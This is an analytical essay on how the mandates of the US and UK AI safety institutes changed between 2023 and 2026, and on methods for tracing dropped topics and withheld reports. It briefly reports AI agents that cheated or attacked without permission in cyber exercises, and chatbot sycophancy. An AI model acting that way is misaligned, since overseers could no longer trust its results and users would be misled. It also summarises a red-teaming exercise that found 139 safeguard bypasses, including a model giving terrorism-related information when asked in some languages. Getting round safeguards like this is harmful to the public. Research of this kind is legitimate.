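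WIRED reported the March 2025 revision in an article that EMEA Tribune reprinted as *Under Trump, AI Scientists Are Told to Remove ‘Ideological Bias’*. NIST deleted "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of members. It also deleted work on tools "for authenticating content and tracking its provenance" and on "labeling synthetic content". It now asked members to prioritize "reducing ideological bias, to enable human flourishing and economic competitiveness".

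Part of that request can be traced to Executive Order 14179, which Trump signed on 23 January 2025. In it he called for AI systems "free from ideological bias" and promised to promote "human flourishing, economic competitiveness, and national security". Whoever drafted the March agreement almost certainly had the order to hand. In April, *Trump's US AI priorities highlight messy interplay of science, politics* (Whitford, 2025) reported that the president's directive on ideological bias had begun to reach government scientists and their partners. That fits WIRED's account, but Whitford may have been describing the same agreement, so the two reports may not be independent.

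A journalist's account of a contract is also weaker evidence than the contract itself. Fast Feed's *Under Trump, AI Scientists Are Told to Remove ‘Ideological Bias’*, an automated summary of the WIRED article, quotes "putting America first" as something the revision emphasised, but the words could be the reporter's own description. A careful coder would leave that phrase out and enter only those that WIRED attributed directly to the agreement.

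Better texts are available for the 2026 relaunch. NIST announced the consortium in 2023 and relaunched it in 2026 through notices in the Federal Register, the US government's official gazette, so the two documents have the same author, form and purpose. In the first, NIST (2023) promised metrics to promote the development and "responsible use of safe and trustworthy AI". In the second, NIST (2026) kept most of the sentence, including "proven, scalable, and interoperable techniques and metrics", but dropped "responsible", "safe" and "trustworthy", leaving the purpose as "to promote the development and use of AI". NIST also dropped a commitment that much of the research would centre on "safer, more trustworthy AI systems", which appears in the copy of the first notice at GovForum (2025).

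On the same day, NIST removed "Safety Institute" from the consortium's name and announced that it would concentrate on "AI measurement, innovation and adoption", including promoting the use of American AI. NIST's *AI Consortium FAQs* provides a standard sentence that members may now use in public, which refers to "innovative and secure development and use of AI".

| Topic | First version, from 2023 | March 2025 | May to July 2026 |
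|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | "Safe and trustworthy AI" in the notice; "AI safety" among members' skills | Gone from the skills | Gone from the name and stated purpose; "secure" in members' standard sentence |
| Unfair treatment | "AI fairness" among members' skills | Gone; "ideological bias" appears | "Bias" in one group's title but not in its described work |
| Synthetic content | Tools to trace and label it | Gone | No mention of labelling; one group covers misinformation |
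| Weapons | A group on chemical and biological security | Not reported | The group restarts |
| Adoption and trade | "Responsible use" of AI | "Economic competitiveness" | "Innovation and adoption"; promotion of American AI |

Only the title of one of the relaunched consortium's six task groups, Bias Effects and Notable Generative AI Limitations (BENGAL), appears to contradict the trend. NIST describes the group's subjects as misinformation, leaks of sensitive information, faulty reasoning and vulnerability to attack. The group aims to let intelligence analysts use language models with confidence, and NIST runs it with IARPA, the research agency of the American intelligence services, which already had a programme of that name. A coder who went by titles would record that work on bias had survived, while one who went by the descriptions would find nothing on AI that treats people unfairly,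 although the title leaves room for it. Investigators therefore need to set the coding rule beforehand, because anyone who chose it after seeing BENGAL could obtain either answer.

The change also did not remove all the unwelcome vocabulary. The description of the group's work includes "misinformation", ten months after the White House told NIST to take that word out of a different document. Another group will build tools for assessing AI's "risks and impacts". The chemical and biological security group has restarted, so some of the gravest risks are still on the agenda even though the word "safety" was dropped.

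It is much less clear how much the research changed along with the text. FedScoop noted that NIST has not shared records of the consortium's meetings, goals or accomplishments. NIST says much of the previous work will continue, but it expected activities to "resume in earnest in August 2026", which suggests that not much was happening before then. If so, the March 2025 revision changed the instructions to a group that was doing little. NIST's new rules will also make the consortium harder to study from outside. Members may describe it publicly only by using the standard sentence or resharing NIST's own announcements, and they must send opinion articles to NIST for clearance. Up to 280 organisations could soon publish the same 2026 wording, so their statements together would count as only one piece of evidence.

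NIST gave its reasons for the changes in the relaunch notice. It was acting under a 2020 statute, "in accordance with" Executive Order 14179 and "as mandated by" the AI Action Plan, the White House's AI strategy of July 2025. The relaunch is therefore a case of openly declared direction. The earlier text was no more neutral in origin, because NIST had tied the 2023 consortium to an order that President Biden signed three days before that year's notice appeared. Since each version followed the president of the day, using the Biden wording as an uninfluenced baseline requires justification.

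The texts therefore provide strong evidence that priorities moved because the government changed, but hardly any that the Commerce Department moved them. The president's orders applied whether or not Commerce shapes NIST's work, so suppose NIST had a 90% chance of rewriting the consortium's purpose if Commerce does and an 80% chance if it doesn't. The likelihood ratio is about 1.1, which would raise a 20% chance of Commerce influence to 22%.

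### Lutnick's task list of June 2025

An investigator can learn more about Commerce from the renaming of the US institute on 3 June 2025, because Lutnick gave his own reasons and a list of tasks along with the new name. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's statement, he complained that national security had long been a pretext for censorship and regulation, and promised that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards". This was an odd description of an institute that had no power to regulate anyone and whose testing agreements were voluntary, but it showed fairly clearly what Lutnick wanted.

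The list has six items. In plain terms, the institute was to:

- develop guidelines for the security of AI systems and help industry write voluntary standards;
- make voluntary agreements with AI companies and lead unclassified tests for national security risks;
- assess American and adversary systems, the adoption of foreign AI and the state of international competition;
- look for backdoors and "malign foreign influence" in adversaries' systems;
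- coordinate with the defence, energy, homeland security and intelligence agencies;
- represent American interests against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments, and help ensure "U.S. dominance" of international standards.

Of the codes in the earlier table, foreign-models applies to two items, weapons to one, and adoption-and-trade to at least the last. Neither unfair treatment nor the labelling of synthetic content appears in the list. The second item limits the tests to "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". "Demonstrable" could be a sensible demand for evidence. It could also exclude dangers that nobody has yet shown in a laboratory, such as a future system escaping human control. A coder should record the ambiguity rather than guess which meaning was intended.

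The last item best fits a commerce ministry, because opposing other countries' regulations is trade diplomacy and a measurement laboratory has no scientific reason to do it. An investigator who had predicted in 2024 that Commerce would steer its testers towards foreign models and export-friendly standards could count two items on this list as successes. The list may still have come from the White House, but its commercial slant is more likely if Commerce helped shape it than if Commerce merely passed on an order. Its likelihood ratio should therefore be higher than that of the consortium's new wording, perhaps 2, which would raise a 20% chance to 33%.

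By 2026, texts from Lutnick and NIST had converged on much the same pattern. Security against cyberattacks and chemical or biological weapons remained a priority, competition and adoption received more attention, and fairness disappeared. The two sets of texts are not independent, because NIST is part of Lutnick's department and he and NIST answer to the same president, so their ratios should not be multiplied.

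### The instruction to edit the risk framework

The AI Action Plan of 23 July 2025, which also called for evaluating Chinese models, gave NIST an unusually specific instruction: to revise its AI Risk Management Framework so that it no longer mentioned misinformation, climate change, or diversity, equity and inclusion. NIST had published the framework in January 2023 as a voluntary guide to help organisations manage the risks of the AI they build or use. Brookings' *Trump's executive orders politicize AI* quotes the instruction and objects that a government which claimed to oppose top-down censorship was practising it. The White House could reply that an elected president may decide what a federal guide covers. On either view, the instruction can be called direction, because the White House gave it in public and anyone can compare the result with it.

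No revised version of NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023) had appeared by early December 2026, more than 16 months after the Action Plan's instruction to revise it. In June, NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* page carried a notice that a revision was under way. In August, the framework's online text had a similar notice at the top, followed by a reminder of the instruction and then the unaltered 2023 wording.

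Sixteen months is not a long delay by NIST's standards. Congress ordered the original framework in a law that took effect in January 2021, and NIST needed two years, three workshops and two public drafts to produce it. NIST also has other work in hand, so the delay need not mean that its scientists are quietly resisting. In April 2026 it released a concept note for a companion guide on "Trustworthy AI in Critical Infrastructure", seven weeks before it left "trustworthy" out of the consortium's purpose, so if the word was banned, the ban had not reached the people who wrote the note.

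While the revision is pending, outsiders have a rare chance to settle their coding scheme before the new text exists. They already have the old version and the exact instruction, so they can work out what literal compliance would look like. The framework's executive summary, for instance, mentions none of the three forbidden subjects by name. But NIST writes there that AI can worsen "inequitable or undesirable outcomes", that responsible practice involves "sustainability", and that trustworthy systems are "fair with their harmful biases managed". An official who followed the Action Plan literally could leave all of those phrases unchanged.

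If the phrases vanish from the new version, NIST will have gone further than its published orders required. Staff might have cut them unprompted in anticipation of trouble, or somebody might have asked for the cuts in private. NIST might also have had a technical reason. If it releases public drafts and comments, as it did for the first version, these would help show whether it gave one. If the phrases survive, that would be modest evidence that NIST's staff still feel free to write about fairness when nobody has expressly told them to stop.

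## Checking whether a topic was dropped, moved or renamed

When a topic disappears from a mission statement, as fairness did from the American consortium's agreement, the work on it may have stopped, moved to another body or continued under a new name. There may also have been little work to begin with, because ministers can promise more at a launch than a new institute has the staff to do. An investigator can often tell which happened by checking who works on the topic, who funds it, which jobs the institute advertises and what it publishes.

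| Record | Work stopped | Work moved | Work renamed | Little work to begin with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | Specialists leave or change subject | Specialists turn up at the other body | Same people, new team name | No specialists before the change |
| Funding | Grants end without renewal | The other body's spending on it grows | Similar grants under another heading | Little or no money before the change |
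| Job advertisements | None after the change | The other body recruits | Same skills, new job titles | None before the change |
| Papers | They tail off after a year or so | The other body publishes them | Same questions, new vocabulary | One or two early pieces |

A paper can come out a year after its authors stopped working on the subject, so staff, grants and job advertisements are the better guide in the first few months after a suspected change.

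A claim that work has moved needs the most checking, because a minister can use it to end the work without appearing to. The body said to have taken over the work should be doing something it wasn't already doing, should still be doing it a year later, and should be able to answer the same question. For example, a university team with a small grant cannot replace an institute's tests of unreleased models unless a company gives the team access to those models.

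### What ministers said in 2023 and 2025

Rishi Sunak announced the UK institute in a speech on 26 October 2023. He said it would test new types of AI, "exploring all the risks, from social harms like bias and misinformation" to the most extreme, according to the transcript *UK Prime Minister Rishi Sunak's speech on AI*. The launch press release of 2 November, the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, has almost the same sentence, so the two texts count as one piece of evidence. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology was more specific in the founding paper, where it listed "biased outputs and reasoning" and "systemic discrimination" among the subjects that early tests would probably cover. It also stated that both safety and security were in scope.

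Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, renamed the institute at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. In the accompanying UK government press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, Kyle said that the institute's work "won't change". That is hard to reconcile with his department's statement in the same release that the institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech".

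Ten days later, Kyle gave two further accounts. In a written statement to Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, Kyle (2025) said the new name better reflected "the priorities they have always focussed on" and that the team's work did not centre on "deciding what counts as bias and discrimination". In a letter to Chi Onwurah, the MP who chairs the Commons committee that scrutinises his department, Kyle (2025) wrote that he had "instructed the Institute to take a leading role in testing AI models" from any country, open or closed, and had "also launched a new criminal misuse team".

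Both documents cover the testing role and the new team, but they differ on who was acting. In the statement, the institute "will take a leading role" and "will also launch" the team. In the letter, Kyle describes both as his own decisions. The letter is the better evidence of ministerial direction because he took responsibility for them when writing to the MP whose job is to question him about them. An outsider who read only the statement could easily conclude that the institute had made these decisions itself and that the minister had only given it a better name.

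The instruction changed less than it seems to, because the founding paper had already committed the institute to considering open-source systems as well as restricted ones. The criminal misuse team was new, however. It was to work with the Home Office on fraud, child abuse images and other crimes.

### The chair and his critics

Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, supported Kyle's version, saying in the press release that the institute's "focus from the start has been on security". Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent body that researches the social effects of data and AI, objected that "any attention to bias in AI applications has been explicitly cut out". He accepted that national security was an essential duty, but said it was unclear whether the government still had a plan for the other harms, according to Say's *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute*.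 The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* quotes Andrew Dudfield of the fact-checking charity Full Fact calling the change "another disappointing downgrade of ethical considerations".

Both sides had a stake in the matter. Hogarth was speaking in a ministry's press release about a body he chaired. The Ada Lovelace Institute stood to lose some influence because, according to the founding paper, the AI institute's tests of social harms were supposed to build on its work and that of other organisations. Comparing their statements with earlier records is more useful than deciding whom to trust.

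Hogarth's earlier account does not fit his claim well. In *Third progress report*, a year before the renaming, Hogarth (2024) described the institute's first major project as "the sociotechnical evaluation of frontier AI systems", meaning tests that cover people and institutions as well as the technology. He listed four areas of testing: misuse, societal impacts, autonomous systems and safeguards. He had also just recruited Chris Summerfield, a cognitive neuroscientist at Oxford, as a research director to lead the work on societal impacts. Security was prominent, since the misuse work concentrated on cyberattacks and on chemical and biological weapons, but an institute interested only in security would not have needed Summerfield's team.

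### The bias study of February 2024

The institute did at least one substantial piece of work on discrimination. It is a case study in a long paper from 9 February 2024, *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* (AI Safety Institute, 2024). A coder who relied on titles would miss it and would wrongly count the American consortium's group on "bias effects".

The study had two parts. In the first, researchers repeated an earlier experiment on stereotypes in AI-generated images with a wider range of newer models. They took the first 12 images each model produced for each prompt. Image quality had improved, but the stereotypes persisted. When prompted for "a poor white person", some models still generated mostly people who were not white.

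The second part was a new test of career advice. The researchers invented teenagers with various interests and personalities, then changed only their sex or their parents' occupations. They set up the language model as the teenager's friend and asked it to recommend a career. When a teenager who liked French and history had affluent parents, one model chose diplomat in 93% of its answers and historian in 4%. For the same teenager with less affluent parents, it chose diplomat in 13% and historian in 74%. The researchers chose careers because the advice could affect a person's future earnings.

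Kyle's "always" is therefore wrong. Work on bias was part of the institute's published plans, and its staff had done some of it. His weaker claim, that the work did not centre on bias, is much easier to defend. In the same paper, the institute said its next studies of societal impacts would focus particularly on "psychological and epistemic impacts", meaning effects on people's minds and beliefs. Four days earlier, Hogarth had described the societal-impacts work without mentioning bias. The vacancies he advertised included team leads for cyber and safeguards, but none specifically for societal impacts. He also reported that Rumman Chowdhury, a data scientist known for her work on algorithmic bias, would no longer be one of his research directors, partly so she could concentrate on other projects.

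So the institute was already moving away from discrimination as a topic a year before the renaming, under a Conservative government and a different technology secretary. It said at the time that it had narrowed its agenda after talking to industry and academics and would test where it could "add most value". The change may owe as much to the institute's own judgement, or the loss of a specialist, as to ministers. A before-and-after comparison with February 2025 as the cut-off would attribute all of this earlier drift to Kyle.

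### The research agenda of May 2025

The AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda*, published less than three months after the renaming, named six areas of risk: cyber misuse, dual-use science (research that can also help people make weapons), criminal misuse, autonomous systems, societal resilience and human influence. It dropped the 2024 heading "societal impacts" but kept most of the topics under it. Human influence covers persuasion, deception and emotional attachment to chatbots. Societal resilience covers how people and businesses use AI and what might go wrong as they come to depend on it. The institute called societal resilience a new activity for 2025, although its societal-impacts work in 2024 had included tracking the tasks people use AI for.

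Some early press coverage therefore exaggerated the change. Meyer (2025), in *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic*, reported that the institute was "no longer keeping an eye on societal risks" and no longer seemed to focus on AI "running amok". Both subjects were in the agenda. Kyle's letter also mentioned possible danger from the models themselves, but Meyer wrote ten days before the letter and could not have seen it.

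Discrimination is absent from all six areas. The clearest sign of what happened to it is one line in the plans for human influence, where the institute proposed to study whether AI advice on "health, relationships, or career issues" improves or harms users' wellbeing. The 2024 experiment had the same subject, but it tested whether a poorer teenager got worse advice than a richer one. The new study would test whether advice is good for people in general, so a keyword search for "career" would wrongly count discrimination as a surviving topic.

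The proposed study could also help show whether researchers avoid topics they expect the ministry to dislike. Researchers collecting data on career advice could easily compare the results by sex and class. If they publish the comparison, they evidently feel free to report on discrimination when their data bear on it. If they recorded sex and class but left the comparison out, someone should ask them why.

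The institute said that its programme had changed in response to AI's abilities and risks, "as well as government and international priorities". It therefore acknowledged that these priorities influenced its agenda, but it did not identify which part of government supplied them or which projects they altered. The institute also said it could not publish the full scope of its research because of its sensitivity, so a topic missing from the agenda may still have staff.

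### Counting the institute's posts

The AI Security Institute had 97 posts on its blog between 5 February 2024 and 26 October 2026. Of these, 25 came before the renaming and 72 after it, with undated posts placed by their position in the list. The table counts each post under one subject, judged from its title and one-line summary. Posts that report tests of several risks count under testing methods, and posts about grants count under the subject of the grants.

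| Main subject | Before 14 February 2025 | After |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks and cyber defence | 1 (4%) | 9 (13%) |
| Chemistry and biology | 0 | 2 (3%) |
| Fraud, child abuse images and other crime | 0 | 3 (4%) |
| Models that misbehave or escape control | 1 (4%) | 18 (25%) |
| Safeguards against misuse | 1 (4%) | 6 (8%) |
| Effects on people and society | 2 (8%) | 8 (11%) |
| Discrimination | 0 | 0 |
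| Testing methods, tools and general results | 12 (48%) | 13 (18%) |
| Partnerships, staff and general news | 8 (32%) | 13 (18%) |

No second coder checked this coding, and some choices are debatable. For example, three posts about agents that cheated or attacked without permission during cyber exercises are counted under misbehaviour. Counting them under cyber instead would raise the cyber count to 12 and cut misbehaviour to 15. Specific subjects also look rarer in the early period than they were, because the institute tended to cover many subjects in one post. Its May 2024 update covered cyber, chemistry, biology, agents and safeguards.

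Work on people and society continued. The eight later posts include experiments on how chatbots persuade people, which the institute's researchers published in *Science*, and a study of whether chatbots inform or mislead voters. Others cover sycophancy (a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear) and whether AI systems admit to being AI when asked. Another post analyses 177,000 tools that AI agents use, to find out what tasks the agents perform.

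It is harder to tell whether such work became more or less prominent. Its share of all posts rose from 8% to 11%. But if the last two rows of the table are excluded because they have no particular subject, its share fell from 40% (two of five posts) to 17% (eight of 46). Five posts are too few to support either conclusion.

Of Sunak's two examples of social harms, misinformation survived under the label "human influence" and bias did not. No title or summary in either period concerns discrimination. The topic had faded long before Kyle excluded it. The 2024 study was the second of the 25 early posts, and the 23 posts between it and the renaming have nothing on discrimination in their titles or summaries. The topic's absence from the 72 later posts is therefore weak evidence of a sudden stop in February 2025, even though the chance of finding none would be only about 5% if the study counts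 as one post in 25 and that rate had continued, which would have produced about three later posts on the subject.

Counting post titles could miss a later study inside a general post, just as it misses the one from 2024. It could also miss papers that may not have a blog post, since the AI Security Institute lists its papers separately. Searching the full texts for "bias" would help, but somebody would have to read the results because the word can have other meanings. On the institute's *Cognitive Science* web page, for a research programme it leads, "biases" are the mistakes that human supervisors make when they judge a model's answers.

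Grants can also show whether a topic was dropped. In October 2024 the institute invited applications for grants of up to £200,000 to study systemic AI safety. The AI Security Institute's *Advancing the field of systemic AI safety* describes this as protecting "societal systems" as people adopt AI. Meyer reported that the invitation had covered the reinforcement of societal biases, for example when emergency services use AI. The institute announced 20 awards in April 2025, seven weeks after it was renamed, so the programme itself survived. The descriptions of those 20 projects are the best place to check whether the institute still funded research on discrimination.

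Later that year, the AI Security Institute's *Navigating the uncharted* set out four priorities for the institute's societal resilience team: overreliance on AI in critical services, emotional dependence, fraud and crime, and financial instability. The team was also interested in jobs, education, healthcare and justice. Unfair treatment could come up in any of those areas, but the institute did not mention it.

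### The Fairness Innovation Challenge

Kyle told Parliament that his department dealt with bias "in other places". One of his two examples was the Fairness Innovation Challenge, a competition for grants to reduce discrimination by AI systems.

The Challenge was older than the institute. CDEI's *Fairness Innovation Challenge call for use cases* (2023) described the plan in June 2023. CDEI, the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, was a unit of DSIT that has since become the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit, so anyone tracing its work has to search under both names. Innovate UK Business Connect's *Fairness Innovation Challenge* (2023) says the competition opened on 16 October 2023, ten days before Sunak announced the institute, and offered up to £400,000 in total. The Open University, one of the winners, says four of the 75 applicants succeeded.

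The Challenge was also nearly over when Kyle cited it in the present tense. It ended in March 2025, at most five weeks later, and the department spent more than £465,000 on it, according to DSIT's *The Fairness Innovation Challenge* (2025). That spending is about 0.7% of what the institute receives in a year. A notice on Contracts Finder (2025), the government's procurement website, records a related £37,040 contract that ran from 2 January to 31 March 2025 with King's College London, another of the winners.

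The four projects did produce useful results:

- Coefficient Systems, a software company, asked language models to rank almost identical CVs under different names and found racial and gender bias that varied with the job. One model favoured women for a human resources post and men for a software post. The company released a free tool that lets developers test their own recruitment software.
- King's College London studied a model for predicting cardiac arrest in hospital patients. It performed worse for people with short medical records, who included younger patients, and its training data reflected hospitals' poorer record of identifying cardiac arrest in women. The team redesigned the model to reduce these problems.
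- The Open University examined its own system for spotting students who need help, which covers more than 200,000 people. It found varying levels of gender and disability bias and wrote a framework for other universities.
- The Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI, tested a model that judges the mood of financial news. It found no significant gap between richer and poorer parts of the world, but did find that the model was inconsistent and easy to mislead.

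DSIT published these findings in December 2025 and called them "a strong foundation for future work", but named no successor programme or new funding. It did include statements from two regulators, the Equality and Human Rights Commission and the Information Commissioner's Office, that their own work on AI was continuing. By then, Kyle had pressed the Turing Institute, one of the four winners, to concentrate on defence and security, which made it less likely to do further work on fairness.

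The Challenge therefore meets none of the conditions for a move. It took over nothing from the institute, and it ended within weeks. It also paid outside teams to examine particular applications, whereas the institute's 2024 study had tested general-purpose models that anyone might ask for advice. Coefficient's project came closest to that study because it compared nine such models, but it compared them only on sorting CVs.

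Kyle's second example was AI assurance, which means checking AI systems so that buyers can trust them. That work did continue, and in September 2025 DSIT published a plan for the assurance industry and promised an £11 million fund for new methods. Discrimination is one of many faults that an assurance firm might look for, so the size of the fund doesn't show how much is spent on detecting it. Kyle described assurance as a way of adopting AI safely across the economy. To show that the institute's work on bias had moved there, an investigator would need to find grants or published tests that deal with discrimination.

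### How much of this was the minister's doing

The new work on crime can be traced to the minister, because Kyle wrote in his letter that he had launched the team. Criminal misuse was one of the six areas in the institute's May 2025 agenda, and by the following spring the institute had published three posts on crime, its first on the subject. The effect of the instruction to test models from everywhere is harder to trace. The first blog posts with Chinese models in their titles or summaries date from July 2026, 17 months after the instruction, though the institute may well have tested others without publishing the results.

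The exclusion of bias was also ministerial direction, since ministers announced it openly, but there was less work on the subject to stop. Suppose there was a 95% chance of finding no posts on discrimination if the exclusion constrained the institute, and an 85% chance if staff would have avoided the subject anyway. The likelihood ratio is only about 1.1, so finding no posts is weak evidence that the exclusion constrained the institute. The exclusion did reduce the institute's freedom to return to the subject. Before February 2025, a researcher who wanted to repeat the career-advice test on newer models could cite the founding paper to support her proposal. Afterwards, she would have had to explain to her managers why she was proposing something that the Secretary of State had told Parliament the institute did not do.

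## Finding reports that were delayed, withheld or taken down

An institute can keep a topic on its agenda, finish the work and still not publish it. An outsider who reads only its publications won't notice. Outsiders can find a missing report by looking for signs that the work existed, such as a promise in a speech, a participant's recollection or a score in the appendix of another report, and then checking whether a publication followed.

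### The Sedley inquiry

*Missing Evidence* (Sedley, 2016) tried to establish how often British departments delayed or buried research they had paid for. Sir Stephen Sedley, a retired appeal judge, led the inquiry for Sense about Science, a charity of which he was a trustee. His team used the Freedom of Information Act to ask 24 ministerial departments and two agencies for a list of every study they had commissioned between July 2013 and July 2015, with the date, the researchers, and when and where the results came out. The team also asked how many were still unpublished.

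Four of the 24 departments and both agencies supplied full lists. Ten departments said finding the information would cost too much, which is a lawful reason to refuse if the cost would exceed about £600. One of the ten was the Cabinet Office, which has since become responsible for the UK institute. The Ministry of Defence's research laboratory said it might need 160 working days.

Sedley had no complete lists from which to calculate how common delay was, so he examined nine known cases. In one, a steering committee approved a review of food banks in June 2013, but the environment department did not publish it until February 2014. In the meantime, a welfare minister argued that people were using food banks more because there were more of them, a claim the review contradicted. The department blamed peer review for the delay. The researchers said the initial peer review was positive and the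 later concerns were about the effect on policy.

Sedley found no recent evidence that departments had suppressed research indefinitely, but good evidence that they had delayed it, sometimes because the findings were awkward. He also found a great deal of disorder. Officials who commission a study move to other jobs, and their successors may not know it exists. He called such studies "ghost research". Rutter, in *Cock-up, not conspiracy, conceals evidence for policy*, put more weight on the disorder than on the politics, but she had contributed to the inquiry, so her reading is not independent. Disorder is therefore a rival explanation for a missing report, though it is more convincing for a forgotten survey than for a test of a famous AI model that several agencies and the model's developer were waiting for.

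Sedley's main recommendation was a public register of commissioned studies. Each entry would give the question, the methods and the timetable for publication, and officials would have to explain any later change. The economist Jonathan Portes warned him that ministers who could no longer delay research would commission less of it. Sedley replied that departments with registers were among the most active in research. However, a department that commissions many studies also has more need of a register. According to Parallel Parliament's *Wednesday 28th June 2017* (2017), when asked about the report in the Lords, the government's spokesman said that departments could already publish research on GOV.UK and that the site's search was improving. Neither would help people learn about unpublished studies.

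### Keeping a register from outside

An outsider can keep a rougher version of Sedley's register. Each entry needs the title or subject of the work, where it was mentioned, and the dates it was finished, published and last checked. Progress reports, conference programmes, contracts and grant announcements mention work before it is published. AI companies sometimes mention government tests in the documents they issue with a new model.

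The institute's reports can also reveal testing beyond their main subject. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), on a Chinese model, has an appendix with scores on nine benchmarks for the American models Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8, from Anthropic, and GPT-5.5, from OpenAI. The US institute had therefore tested all three, though it may never have planned a separate report on any of them.

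The average publication lag of published reports is misleading because it leaves out every report that is still waiting. Suppose a register lists eight finished reports. The institute published five of them, after 2, 3, 3, 5 and 6 months. The other three are still unpublished 4, 9 and 12 months after completion. The average lag for the five published reports is 3.8 months, which leaves out the two longest delays.

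The usual remedy is the Kaplan–Meier estimate, which medical researchers use when some patients are still alive at the end of a study. It counts each unpublished report as "at least this long":

S(t) = product of (1 − dᵢ ÷ nᵢ) for every publication date up to t

S(t) is the estimated share of reports still unpublished t months after completion. For each lag at which any reports were published, dᵢ is the number published at that lag and nᵢ is the number that had waited at least that long.

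| Months after completion | Reports waiting (n) | Published (d) | Estimated share still unpublished |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 1 | 88% |
| 3 | 7 | 2 | 63% |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 47% |
| 6 | 3 | 1 | 31% |

Only four reports are counted as waiting at five months because one unpublished report is just four months old and drops out of the calculation. The median lag is five months, compared with three if only published reports are counted, and about 31% of reports remain unpublished after six months. The curve levels off above zero, which suggests that some reports may never be published. The method assumes that new reports are as likely to be published as old ones, and as quickly, so an investigator who suspects that a new minister changed the policy should calculate separate curves for work finished before and after the minister arrived.

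It can be hard to tell when a report was finished. The GLM-5.2 report is dated 8 July 2026 on its cover, but the text includes the company's market value on 17 July, so somebody was still editing it at least nine days later. Nine days hardly matters, but the same check could reveal months of revision in another report.

### The red-teaming report of October 2024

In October 2024, about 40 AI researchers spent two days red-teaming (attacking) AI systems at a security conference in Arlington, Virginia. NIST, the US institute's parent laboratory, organised the exercise with Humane Intelligence, an AI safety organisation, under NIST's ARIA testing programme. The exercise is therefore evidence about NIST rather than the institute itself.

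The most detailed public account is a WIRED article of August 2025, which The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps* summarises. The researchers attacked Meta's Llama language model, the AI platform Anote, Synthesia's video avatar generator and a security product from Robust Intelligence. They found 139 new ways around the systems' safeguards. Llama, for example, gave information about joining terrorist groups to people who asked in Russian, Marathi, Telugu or Gujarati. Other systems disclosed personal data or gave guidance for cyberattacks. The teams also tested NIST's own guide to the risks of generative AI and found some of its categories too vague to use.

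NIST did not publish the completed report. A participant confirmed this in a blog post, *unofficial publication* (2025), dating the episode to January 2025 and inviting readers to "draw your own conclusions" about the reason. The post is first-hand evidence that the report existed and was not published, but it only hints at why. If the report was finished by January, it had been delayed at least eight months when the participant wrote in September, so a register should record the lag as "eight months or more".

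WIRED's unnamed sources said, according to The Decoder, that officials kept the findings private to avoid clashing with the incoming Trump administration. "Incoming" places the decision before 20 January 2025, when Joe Biden was president and Gina Raimondo was Commerce Secretary. Nobody has publicly named the official who made it, and NIST and the Commerce Department declined to comment. If WIRED's sources are right, this was anticipation, because officials were trying not to displease people who did not yet have power over them. It was also interference, because the reason had nothing to do with quality, law or security. The Decoder's headline phrase, "political pressure", suggests that somebody pressed NIST, which the sources did not say.

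Other possible reasons don't explain why the report stayed unpublished after January. A former NIST employee said that similar studies had been very difficult to release under Biden too, which points to an older habit of caution, and the criticism of NIST's guide may have embarrassed NIST itself. But Trump's appointees could have released the report at any time, and the AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for much the same kind of testing.

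The episode became public because NIST had invited dozens of outsiders, who knew what they had found and could talk about it. When an institute tests a model with its own staff under a confidentiality agreement, no outsiders can reveal what the tests found.

### The notice that disappeared in May 2026

On 5 May 2026 the US institute announced in NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had agreed to let it test their models before release. By the afternoon of 11 May the announcement was no longer at its address, which led to an error message and later to the institute's general page, according to Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026).

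An automated link checker would have flagged the error message but not the redirect, because a redirected link leads to a working page. Comparing saved copies of the text avoids this problem. Subscribing to an agency's e-mails also helps, because a web editor cannot delete a sent message. NIST had sent the announcement to its subscribers as a bulletin, so the wording survived.

Axios' *AI executive action stalled by infighting* (2026) reports, citing one unnamed source, that the institute's staff were told to remove the page without being given a reason. The White House and the Commerce Department declined to comment on the record.

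The notice was more likely removed because of a dispute over which part of government should test AI than because Commerce wanted to hide bad news. It contained no findings about any model, and Commerce had good reason to leave it up, since it credited Lutnick's direction and said that the older agreements had been renegotiated to reflect his instructions. Zakrzewski, Nakashima and Tiku reported that month, in *In turf battle over AI, U.S. spy agencies vie for more sway*, that Commerce officials were fighting national security aides over a plan to give the intelligence agencies a larger role. One of their sources called it a "knife fight". A White House official also told Axios that any policy announcement would come directly from the president, which would be a reason to remove one that Commerce had already made. If either explanation is right, the missing page is evidence of the parent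 department's weakness.

### The order to stop publishing

On 2 June Trump signed the order on advanced AI and security. A week later the *Wall Street Journal* reported that administration officials had told the institute to pause its public reports on AI models while the government put the order into effect. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* relays the story and names Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, as one of those officials. He works in the White House rather than in Commerce.

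The Journal's unnamed sources said the reason for the instruction was security, amid concern that people could misuse advanced models, including Anthropic's Mythos, for cyberattacks or biological weapons. The only official comment came from a White House spokeswoman, who called Trump's AI agenda "a whole-of-government effort" and did not explain the pause. The institute was expected to keep testing models and sharing the results inside government.

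Many later accounts of the instruction are based on that one article. Senator Budd's letter of protest (Budd, 2026) and Congressman Khanna's letter to Lutnick (Khanna, 2026) both cite the Journal for it. An investigator should count the article and both letters as one piece of evidence that the instruction existed.

The Standing's *White House orders federal AI-testing unit CAISI to stop publishing model evaluations* (2026) misreports NIST's deleted notice of 5 May. It says that the institute had "already published more than 40 model evaluations", when it had published only a few. In the notice, NIST said that the institute had *completed* more than 40, some of them on models that companies had not released.

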